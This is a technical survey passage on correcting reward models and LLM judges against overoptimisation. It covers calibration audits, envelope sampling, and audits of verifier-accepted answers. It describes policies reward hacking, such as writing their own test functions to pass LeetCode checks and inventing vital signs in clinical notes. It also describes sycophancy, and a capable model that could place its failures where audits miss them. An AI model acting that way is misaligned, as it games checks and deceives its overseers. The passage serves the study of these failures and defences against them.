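A second experiment, on voting, resembles optimisation more closely. Kim and colleagues estimated the density ratio between two surveys and raised it to increasing powers to create extreme shifts. Raising the ratio to the power q is an exponential tilt with q in place of β and the log ratio in place of the reward. The uncorrected forest's error grew steadily with q. A ridge auditor kept the error low. A tree auditor did so only when a tree had also generated the shift, and left considerable errors when a logistic model had generated it. The auditor therefore has to search over the kind of function that describes the shift.

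In both experiments, demographics determined the shift, regardless of where the predictor was wrong, whereas a policy trained against the predictor's scores moves towards high scores, including those that are high by mistake. The theorem covers both kinds of shift, but the experiments don't show how hard it is to include the right density ratio for such a policy.

### A calibrated score on a single prompt

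With an exact exponential tilt on one prompt, the developer knows the form of the density ratio in advance. It is exp(β · f(x))/Z, which depends on the output only through its score. Calibration is then enough, without any subgroups:

1. The tilt makes all outputs with the same score v likelier by the same factor, so the mix of outputs at that score doesn't change.
2. If their labels averaged v under the reference model, they still average v afterwards.
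3. Mean true reward therefore equals the mean score at every β.
4. The mean score never falls as β rises, because its derivative is the variance of the score under the current policy.

If the score is perfectly calibrated on the reference model's answers to one prompt, no amount of optimisation against it can lower true reward on that prompt. The same is true of best-of-n sampling on one prompt, because the weight it gives an output also depends only on the score and rises with it.

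This argument is derived from the definitions rather than taken from a paper. The closest published result is in *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026), which combines several easily computed rewards to steer models that generate text, images or molecular structures. The paper shows that, for a single fixed context, the gain in true reward from a tilt equals the covariance, under the reference model, between true reward and the density ratio. When the score is calibrated, this equals the covariance between the score and an increasing function of the score, which can't be negative. The paper's lower bound on the gain applies to weak tilts, where a calibrated score yields a gain of about β times its variance.

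That bound also shows that calibration alone isn't enough. A score that gives every answer the prompt's average quality is perfectly calibrated, but its variance is zero, so optimising against it achieves nothing. Sargood and colleagues prove that no combination of the cheap rewards can recover differences in quality that those rewards don't reflect.

### Why many prompts break the argument

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) shows that, when the chance of each label given the input stays the same, calibration carries over to a new distribution if the average true outcome among inputs with the same score doesn't change. A tilt on one prompt meets this condition because it doesn't change the mix of outputs at each score. For several prompts, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) writes the ratio of new to old probability as exp(β · f(x))/Z(prompt),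 with a separate normalising constant for each prompt. Two outputs with the same score but different prompts can then get different weights, which can change the mix at that score.

Take two equally common prompts, each with two kinds of answer:

| | Share of the prompt's answers | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, high-scoring | 10% | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Prompt A, low-scoring | 90% | 0.55 | 0.6 |
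| Prompt B, high-scoring | 90% | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Prompt B, low-scoring | 10% | 0.55 | 0.1 |

The score is perfectly calibrated over the two prompts together. Answers that score 0.75 are worth 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75 on average, and answers that score 0.55 are worth 0.55. The average residual is also zero on each prompt separately. Optimisation still lowers true reward:

| β | Mean score | Mean true reward |
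|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.654 |
| 10 | 0.694 | 0.627 |
| 20 | 0.736 | 0.571 |

Before optimisation, high-scoring answers make up 10% of the total on prompt A, where the score ranks the answers the wrong way round, and 90% on prompt B, where the high score is deserved. At β = 10, they become 4.5 times as common on prompt A but only 1.1 times as common on prompt B, where they had little room to increase.

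Multicalibration repairs this if C contains the right functions of the prompt, such as 1/Z(prompt). The density ratio is 1/Z(prompt) multiplied by exp(β · f(x)), and multicalibration covers products of a function c(x) in C and a function of the score. The developer can estimate Z without labels by sampling many answers to a prompt and averaging exp(β · f(x)). Getting enough labels for each prompt is harder. With thousands of prompts and one or two labelled answers to each, the developer has to calibrate on groups of similar prompts, and prompts like A and B can end up in the same group.

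Real training also departs from the exact tilt. A gradient step changes the probabilities of many related outputs at once, whether or not they have the same score. Suppose half of the outputs that score 0.6 are worth 1.0 and half are worth 0.2. An exact tilt on one prompt keeps the two halves equally likely. But if the poor outputs all open with the same stock phrase, a network may learn that phrase sooner than it learns whatever the good outputs have in common. The outputs that score 0.6 would then be worth less than 0.6 on average, although no score has changed.

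### Rare bad outputs

The derivation also assumes perfect calibration, and a very small departure from it can ruin the policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple setting in which the reference model usually gives a good output and occasionally a bad one, and the reward model mistakenly scores the bad outputs higher.

Suppose bad outputs have probability 0.01 and a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores them +1. Good outputs have a true reward of 0 and are scored 0. The model overrates bad outputs by 2, so the average residual is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and the model passes an audit at α = 0.05. A better auditor wouldn't help, because even a function that picks out the bad outputs perfectly gives no more than 0.02.

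At β = 10, the tilt multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^10, or about 22,000. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 222:1, so the policy gives bad outputs about 99.5% of the time. Mean true reward falls from −0.01 to nearly −1, while the mean score rises from 0.01 to nearly 1. The density ratio on bad outputs is 99.6, which raises the average residual from 0.02 to 1.99. The bound αW is about 5, which is uninformative because the largest possible residual is 2. Keeping the average residual below 0.1 after optimisation would require an α of about 0.001, and auditing rare groups that finely needs many labels.

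Starting out rare does little to stop bad outputs from becoming common under a tilt. They make up half of the total when e^β equals the initial odds against them. This happens at β = 4.6 for outputs that start at one in a hundred, 6.9 for one in a thousand, and only 13.8 for one in a million.

Partial corrections also do little. In the full model, there are many kinds of bad output, and each label corrects the score of only one kind. With 100 equally common kinds and β = 10, correcting 90 lowers the share of bad outputs from 99.5% to 95.7%. Correcting 99 still leaves it at 69%, because the policy shifts to the remaining kind. Corrections are far more useful if the errors share a recognisable pattern, because an auditor could then generalise from one kind to the others.

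Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a bound by change of measure that doesn't depend on a subgroup class. Their measure of success is true reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The loss from training on a corrected reward r instead of the true reward is at most

(β/2) × (largest density ratio) × (variance of r's error on the labelled distribution)

The largest ratio is taken over every policy on a path between the one trained on r and the one trained on the true reward. The bound uses the variance of the error, so positive and negative errors on different outputs can't cancel as they can in an average residual. But the bound can be very loose. For the uncorrected reward in the example above, it is about 20, while the actual loss is 1.45.

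In an experiment on clinical notes, they corrected an LLM judge and then trained a policy against it. The original judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs and so overrated notes that invented them. To correct it, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes from the reference model. Training against the revised judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. The notes' average quality, as rated by a stronger language model in place of physicians, fell from 0.651 to 0.563. The experiment used very few labels and rewrote instructions instead of fitting a function to residuals, but the correction failed for the same reason as in the simple model. Notes with invented vital signs were too rare for a small sample to reveal the problem. The next section covers their remedy, envelope sampling, which draws the labelled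 outputs from a different distribution.

### Errors in the correction itself

The correction is also a learned function, and a policy can exploit its mistakes as readily as the original reward model's. Suppose an audit finds that answers under 400 words are underrated by 0.05 for every 100 words below that length. A linear correction adds 0.05 to a 300-word answer and 0.10 to a 200-word answer, which is right, but it also adds 0.19 to a 20-word answer. If the reference model almost never writes 20-word answers, neither the audit nor a final audit on held-out outputs from the same model has labels to show whether this bonus is correct. Training can then push the policy towards one-line answers.

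Even random errors in the correction inflate the score after optimisation. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and independent of the rest of the score, a tilt on one prompt raises their average from zero to βs². With s = 0.1 and β = 10, the corrected reward model overrates the policy's outputs by 0.1 on average. Independent errors waste optimisation pressure without lowering true reward, unlike errors concentrated on a poor kind of output, such as the one-line answers.

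*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* measures how well corrections to LLM judges carry over to new tasks. It covers 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarisation and code, with 1,176 transfers from one task to another. Each judge gives the probability that an answer is correct. Platt scaling of these probabilities, fitted on the original task, had a harm rate of 0.34 on the new task. Fitting a simpler, one-parameter curve to 16 labels from the new task reduced the harm rate to 0.09.

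Reweighting the original labels by the density ratio solves the problem in principle, provided the chance of each label given the input stays the same. It worked on artificial shifts designed to test it but failed on the natural tasks. The paper attributes the failure to the representation, which used only word counts from the questions and was too poor to estimate the ratio well. It also proves that without assumptions about how labels depend on inputs, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled examples. For example, if the pass rate on the new task could be either 25% or 75% and the unlabelled data look the same in both cases, any score is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

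These results come from changing the task, without optimising a policy against the judge. Twelve of the 13 judges are small open models, and each transfer was tested on only 24 items. Still, the results suggest that a few labels from the new distribution can help more than a careful correction fitted on the old one.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then exploit these rare errors while incurring only a small penalty.

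Suppose the reward model overrates an output by more than t with probability 1/t³, so that an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average reward, all of it error. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.15. With errors above a million, producing them once in 100,000 outputs yields the same 10 points at a divergence of about 0.0003. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would require a divergence of about 5,000.

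The general theorem is that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's average true reward can exceed the reference model's only by an amount that approaches zero as the divergence does.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while the bound αW depends on the ratio's largest value. In the first example above, the ratio is ten million on the extreme outputs, although the divergence is only 0.15. An audit does not protect against this, because a million labelled outputs from the reference model would have only about a one in a thousand chance of including any of those extreme outputs.

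Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for light tails. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. They warn that independence probably fails in practice, and that a weaker condition isn't enough. In their counterexample, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other outputs have none. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs with lucky errors. (The paper puts the limit of true reward at 0, but the calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range. Either way, it stops growing.)

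The example also shows why calibration has to condition on the score. This reward model is unbiased at each level of true reward, but it is badly calibrated, because outputs that score 10 have an average true reward of only about 0.6. Recalibrating its top scores would correct this overestimate.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were approximately normal. Scores on random strings of tokens were also mostly consistent with light tails. A direct search for high-scoring strings found little to exploit, since using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of about 13. However, they could not search all possible strings, and both models are old and small.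 They suspect that the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues measured came from dependence between error and quality, not from heavy tails.

The basic correction loop keeps scores between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails, but they can still occur when the correction is made to the log-odds or to a raw Bradley–Terry reward. Limiting the range doesn't make a reward model safe either, since the rare bad outputs described above caused harm even though the only scores were 0 and 1.

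### Failures that a model can choose

All the guarantees in this section concern averages. An average residual of 0.001 might mean a tiny error on every output or a complete failure on one output in a thousand. The difference may matter little for a chat assistant, but rare complete failures could be disastrous in a system that writes security software.

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises this problem in its research agenda. The team hopes to prove that certain training methods produce honest systems, and expects such proofs to guarantee success in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats the failures as randomly distributed over the data. The team thinks the worst case for safety is a sufficiently advanced model that can strategically control where they fall.

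The agenda is about honesty and methods such as debate between AI systems, but the argument applies equally to a corrected reward model. A policy that could recognise the outputs on which the reward model errs might behave well on nearly every prompt and fail only on the few where failure does the most harm. If it fails on one prompt in 10,000, those failures add at most 0.0001 to the average residual on a 0-to-1 scale, even when the audit uses the policy's own outputs. The team suggests continued training during deployment as a partial answer, and averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides anything important. It doesn't think continued training is enough where one dishonest answer could cause serious harm.

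## Choosing which outputs to label

An audit can only find errors in the kinds of output it samples. The reference model seldom writes the outputs that a policy will later exploit, so finding errors in them by labelling more of the reference model's outputs takes many labels. The developer can instead label outputs from a policy optimised against the current judge, or keep labelling while the policy trains.

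### What each source reaches

Labelling outputs from the reference model reveals where the judge scores common outputs too high or too low, but such a sample mostly misses rare outputs. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the showy answer 5% of the time, so eight labelled outputs would include a showy one only about a third of the time. If the developer first optimised a policy against the uncorrected reward model at β = 10, showy answers would make up 42.5% of its outputs, and a sample of eight would almost certainly include one.

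Labels from that policy can miss outputs that the judge underrates. Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers are plain and 10% are elaborate. The judge scores plain answers 0.2 when they deserve 0.8, and correctly scores elaborate ones 0.5. At β = 20, the optimised policy gives plain answers only about 2% of the time. Nearly all the labels on its outputs would confirm the judge's score for elaborate answers, and the policy would still rarely give plain answers, even though they are better. A few labels on the reference model's outputs would reveal the error.

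Labelling the policy's outputs during training reveals each exploit as it becomes common. Developers usually do this through iterated RLHF, collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model between rounds. Each round needs new labels and another training run. This method catches an error only after the policy has begun to exploit it, and it misses good outputs that the policy has stopped producing.

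### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues look for a single labelling distribution that covers every policy training might plausibly produce. They start from their change-of-measure bound in the previous section, which is β/2 times the recalibration error times the coverage factor. The recalibration error is the variance of the corrected score's error, and more labels reduce it. The coverage factor is the largest density ratio between the relevant policies and the labelling distribution, and the choice of what to label controls it.

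The relevant policies depend on the true reward, which the developer doesn't know. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider a set of plausible rewards and the policy each would produce. For each output, they take the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. These maxima usually add up to more than one, so the researchers divide each by the total, Z, to get a probability distribution called the envelope.

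Suppose there are three outputs and two plausible policies. One policy gives the outputs probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the other gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. The maxima are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, so Z is 1.7 and the envelope is 47%, 47% and 6%. Neither policy is more than 1.7 times as likely as the envelope to produce any given output. If the developer labelled outputs from the first policy alone, the second policy would be eight times as likely as the labelling distribution to produce the second output. No labelling distribution has a smaller largest ratio than the envelope, because any other distribution gives some output a lower probability than the envelope does, and for that output the ratio for one of the policies exceeds Z.

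The set of plausible rewards contains every reward close enough to the current judge. The difference between the two may have a standard deviation of at most M over the outputs of the judge-optimised policy, and a range of at most S. If that policy gives an output probability s, the output's maximum is

s / [s + (1 − s) · exp(−βσ)], where σ is the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S

The formula needs only s, which the developer can compute from the policy. Dividing the maximum by s gives a weight that falls as s rises, so the envelope resembles the judge-optimised policy but gives more weight to outputs that policy rarely produces. For example, if the judge-optimised policy produces three outputs with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, βS = 4, and M is large enough that S is always the tighter limit, the envelope gives them probabilities of about 45%, 38% and 16%.

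The developer can sample from the envelope by rejection:

1. Optimise a policy against the current judge.
2. Draw an output from that policy and compute its probability s.
3. Keep the output with probability exp(−βS) times its weight, and otherwise discard it.
4. Label the outputs that survive, correct the judge, and train the reference model against the corrected judge.

In the three-output example, the sampler keeps about 4% of its draws. Discarded outputs don't need labels, but the number of draws can grow very large as βS increases. One of the paper's simulations would need about 240,000 draws for each output kept. A developer can instead train a policy on the judge's score plus a bonus for rare outputs, which produces the envelope directly. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this only in settings small enough to list every output.

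The theory assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within the chosen distance of the current judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that the developer typically can't verify this. A larger distance makes the assumption more likely to hold but raises Z and weakens the bound.

They also prove that envelope sampling needs close to the fewest possible labels in the simple model of rare bad outputs. If bad outputs come in 100 equally common kinds and make up 1% of the reference model's outputs, seeing every kind takes about 52,000 reference-model outputs on average. A distribution that produced only bad outputs would still take about 520. When optimisation is strong enough, the number of labels envelope sampling needs is of the same order as 520. As before, an auditor that generalised from one kind to another could need far fewer.

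### Clinical notes

In the clinical-notes experiment described earlier, eight labelled notes from the reference model failed to correct the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues also had the judge's scoring rubric rewritten using eight notes from the envelope. They ran both versions with three random seeds. Qwen3-4B wrote the notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, Qwen3-8B judged how complete they were, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the labels.

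After 128 updates of training with envelope labels, 1.0% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs, compared with 19.8% after training with reference-model labels. Average quality with envelope labels was 0.658, 0.095 higher than with reference-model labels (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150) but barely above the untrained model's 0.651. The envelope labels therefore prevented the harm seen with reference-model labels but did not clearly improve quality over the untrained model.

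In one envelope sample, the doctor told the patient that the vital signs looked "completely normal", without giving numbers. The note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other readings, and the judge missed the invention and gave it full marks. Rubrics revised using envelope labels gave the lowest mark for vital signs to any note with invented readings, while those revised using reference-model labels only capped or reduced the mark. The rubric printed for one seed in the reference-model group did warn against inventing readings, so those labels hadn't hidden the problem completely.

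The experiment provides little evidence about the bound. The smallest S allowed was 2 and M was 1, which is enough to include every possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so the closeness assumption holds automatically. The sampler keeps a share Z · exp(−βS) of its draws. With β = 10 and a target of keeping 80%, Z is therefore at least about 400 million, which is so large that the bound guarantees nothing useful.

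The sampler also worked differently from the small example above. A whole note has a tiny probability, and each extra word lowers it further, so keeping 80% of the draws meant discarding roughly the fifth of notes with the most predictable text, which will often be the shortest. This filter doesn't directly identify rare kinds of content.

### Does the envelope beat the judge-optimised policy?

The second experiment used trivia questions for which the user suggests a wrong answer. Qwen3.8-27B could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time because its prompt included the relevant facts. Dandapanthula and colleagues prompted the judge to reward agreement with the user. The exponential tilt, which they computed exactly at β = 4, raised the error rate to 37.7% before any correction. Each label then replaced the judge's score for one answer to one question.

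The table adds labels drawn from the judge-optimised policy to both experiments. The clinical-note figures are for 64 training updates, the only length at which the paper tested all three sources. The sycophancy figures are for 256 labels.

| Source of the labels | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes | Wrong trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 15.1% | 0.589 | 33.5% |
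| Judge-optimised policy | 0.5% | 0.680 | 4.8% |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 0.666 | 2.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from labelling the judge-optimised policy's outputs. On clinical notes, the envelope's extra filtering brought no measurable gain. Over the three seeds, 17 of the 24 notes each method selected were the same, and labelling the optimised policy's outputs directly led to about one fewer unsupported claim per note. The envelope did better on trivia, where covering all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with 1,055 from the judge-optimised policy and more than 14,000 from the reference model.

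The trivia correction can't generalise across questions, so the experiment exaggerates the advantage over reference-model labels. Among 256 reference-model answers, about eight agree with the user's mistake, and the judge overrates all of them. An auditor with a feature for agreement could use those eight to correct the score for every question. Outside this experiment, users are sometimes right, so the auditor would also need to distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one.

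The envelope's weighting matters more in a simulation with four kinds of bad output. All four had a true reward of −1, but the judge scored them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The judge-optimised policy produced almost only the first kind, so labelling its outputs left the loss above 3.4, compared with about 4 before correction. With 64 envelope labels, the loss fell below 0.2. A developer could also correct the scores for the first kind, optimise again, and find the others in turn, but this would take more training runs.

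The envelope can't distinguish harmful rare outputs from harmless ones before someone labels them. In the same simulation, cutting the loss by over 90% took 16 labels with five possible outputs and 64 with seventeen. Text has far too many rare outputs to label individually, so a practical correction has to generalise from labelled outputs to unlabelled ones.

### Auditing accepted answers

In coding and mathematics, developers often train against a verifier, an automated check such as a few unit tests. A slower, more thorough check, such as a full test suite, can supply the label. If the verifier scores a pass as 1, the residual is 1 for a response that passes the verifier but fails the more thorough check. Researchers call these accepted errors hacks.

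*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, proves that a training record without such labels can't reliably reveal hacks. Suppose every accepted response is correct in one world, and half of them are wrong in another. The same verifier accepts the same responses in both worlds, so training produces the same scores, updates and logs. Any monitor that uses only these gives the same result in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. The developer needs audits, or other knowledge of what a correct response looks like.

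Their method audits each accepted response at random, with a fixed probability. From the hacks it catches, it estimates h, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that would raise the probability of hacks fastest. Dividing each caught hack's contribution by the audit probability makes the estimate correct on average. If g is the direction that raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest, the training step becomes

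g − λ · (the part of h at right angles to g)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Using only that part of h means that, for a small step, the correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate rises. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, accepted responses are either hacks or correct. Any probability that the correction removes from hacks must therefore go to correct responses.

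Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, with an artificial task. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the method audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

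The guarantee assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every hack the policy produces, so it is narrower than these results suggest. Partial audits can still work if the hacks they catch give roughly the right direction for the correction. But a low audit probability makes the estimate noisy, so a correction that is right on average can push the policy the wrong way on a particular step.

### Which answers to audit

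Random audits may not be the best use of a limited budget. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The difference, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it.

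A hack gains most when few other responses in its group pass. If k of K responses pass and the rest get the same lower reward, the advantage of each pass is

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k)]

With 16 responses, this is 3.75 when one passes, 1.68 when four pass, and 0.56 when twelve pass. Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they use up a budget equal to a fixed fraction of all the passes in the batch. They select groups by pass count and don't try to predict which responses are hacks.

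Catching a hack isn't enough if the penalty is too weak. In one of Li and colleagues' environments, a pass earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If every pass in a group is a hack and the audit lowers their rewards to 0.5, all responses have the same reward and the group has no effect on training. Li and colleagues instead set a caught hack's reward as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it, which gives 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. This exactly reverses the advantages in such a group, so training discourages the hacks.

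The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. The policy could pass by writing its own version of the test function, and about a quarter of its responses were already hacks at the start. With a budget of 33% of passes, auditing the groups with the fewest passes nearly eliminated hacks within about ten training steps in all three seeds. With the same penalty and budget rule, auditing random groups left hacks at 36% to 52% of responses in the last ten of the 40 steps, and auditing random individual responses left them at 46% to 56%. Without audits, the rate was 53%. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also used about half as many labels as either random method, because passes became less common as hacks disappeared.

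Both the budget and the penalty mattered. A budget of 20% still worked in two runs, but a budget of 10% left hack rates of 40% and 45%. In another comparison, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step was no better than auditing eight random groups when a caught hack received the ordinary failure reward. The hack rate was 46% with that reward and 0.04% with the stronger penalty.

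Two more elaborate corrections didn't improve the final result. One scales up the penalty on each caught hack to account for unaudited hacks. At a 28% audit rate in Countdown-Code, an arithmetic environment, this lowers a caught hack's reward from −0.8 to about −5.9. The other applies a similar scaling to the advantages of a whole group. Both match a full audit on average under suitable conditions, and both reduced hacks in Countdown-Code to about 2% or less. But the resulting policies were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with the simpler method. On LeetCode, Li and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between the group-level correction and the simpler method, though accuracy there barely changed even when hacks were widespread.

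Auditing every pass in Countdown-Code gave accuracy within about two points of the simpler method, which used 28% as many labels. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to noise and to how the corrections allocated audits, since both corrections are meant to produce the same average update as a full audit. They also tried the method of Moya and colleagues in this environment, but the original version made the policy collapse within one step, so they switched to an adapted version.

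A labelled sample also helped predict the outcome of training. Using about 1,000 prompts at the starting point, Li and colleagues calculated the total advantage that hacks would still receive under each audit plan. A positive total meant that training would still favour hacks. The sign of the total correctly predicted whether hacks would persist or nearly disappear in 33 of 39 runs, but its size was a poor guide to which plan would work better. All the runs came from the same two environments.

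Both studies used small models, and their more resource-intensive checks were still practical to run on every response for measurement. Both also treated those checks as reliable. If such a check misses some kinds of errors, the corrected training can push the policy towards making them.

### A judge's calibration as the policy changes

Developers usually measure a judge's calibration on a fixed set of outputs. Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured it on a policy's own answers during training. Their judge, built by their company, FuturixAI, estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct without seeing the answer key. It averages its predictions over different orders of the options, then adjusts them with Platt scaling. The abstract mentions about a hundred calibration labels, but the training runs used 1,024. These labels were for other models'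 answers, and the adjustment stayed fixed throughout training.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps and produced 25,600 answers. The judge's binned calibration error on answers from the changing policy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that had the same underlying model and calibration procedure but used ordinary next-token probabilities. Training with the calibrated judge raised the policy's accuracy on a 500-problem test from 72.2% to 76.8%, while training on the answer key raised it to 76.9%. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so most of the gain came from the judge's scores.

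The judge was biased on difficult problems, which the overall figure didn't show. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The average residual was therefore +0.11. Some of this overrating may be harmless, because it cancels out in training if it is equal for all answers to a problem. Overrating wrong answers more than right ones would still mislead the policy. Platt scaling can't correct the bias separately for difficult problems, because it fits one curve to all problems.

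### Searching these samples for subgroups

None of these four methods searches for biased subgroups. The envelope experiments replace individual scores or rewrite a rubric. The two audit methods adjust training in response to individual hacks, and Agnihotri and Kapoor recalibrate the judge's readout. The samples from all four methods could still supply the labels for the residual audit described earlier.

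A simple version would label equal numbers of outputs from the reference model and the judge-optimised policy, and run the audit on the combined sample. Suppose the judge overrates by 0.2 a kind of output that makes up 1% of the reference model's outputs and 30% of the optimised policy's. With 200 labels from each source, the sample contains about 62 examples of this kind, and the bias is about three standard errors from zero. If all 400 labels came from the reference model, the sample would contain only about four examples, too few for a realistic chance of detecting the bias. Including reference-model outputs also lets the audit find common outputs that the judge underrates.

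Mixing the sources also improves the change-of-measure bound. No output can be more than twice as likely under the judge-optimised policy as in an equal mixture of that policy's outputs and those from one other source. If the corrected judge passes the audit at tolerance α on the mixture, and the subgroup class contains the rescaled density ratio, the judge overrates that policy's outputs by at most 2α on average. The guarantee doesn't cover the next policy, which the developer will train against the corrected judge and which may exploit different errors.

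For an audit based on comparisons, the developer can pair an answer from the reference model with one from the optimised policy to the same prompt. If the optimised policy has learned to offer further help three times in an answer, these pairs contrast answers with and without the repeated offers, which pairs drawn only from the reference model might never do. The developer still needs to randomise the order of the answers and hide which model wrote each one.

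Labels from audits during training need more care. Both audit methods check only responses that the verifier accepts, so their residuals can reveal overrating but not underrating. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also leaves some accepted responses with no chance of selection, and reweighting can't recover the missing information. Using a small part of the budget to audit responses drawn at random from the full set, including rejected ones, would fix both problems. The developer should record each response's chance of selection so that the auditor can give more weight to kinds of response that the sampling underrepresents.

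With such a sample, an auditor could use the errors found in individual responses to derive a general correction. On the LeetCode problems, whether a response defines its own test function would probably predict most of the hacks, so the developer could lower the scores of unaudited responses that do this. Some of these responses also solve the problem properly, so the correction should reflect the group's average residual instead of treating every response as a failure. On the mathematics problems, the auditor could use the policy's past success rate on similar problems to correct the judge's overconfidence on difficult ones.

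After changing the judge, the developer can reuse old labels by recalculating the residuals with the new scores, within the limits described earlier. The developer still needs a random sample of outputs from each new policy. With 400 labels and scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average residual is at most 0.05, so an average overrating of 0.2 would be easy to detect. Finding out which kinds of output cause it may take more labels.
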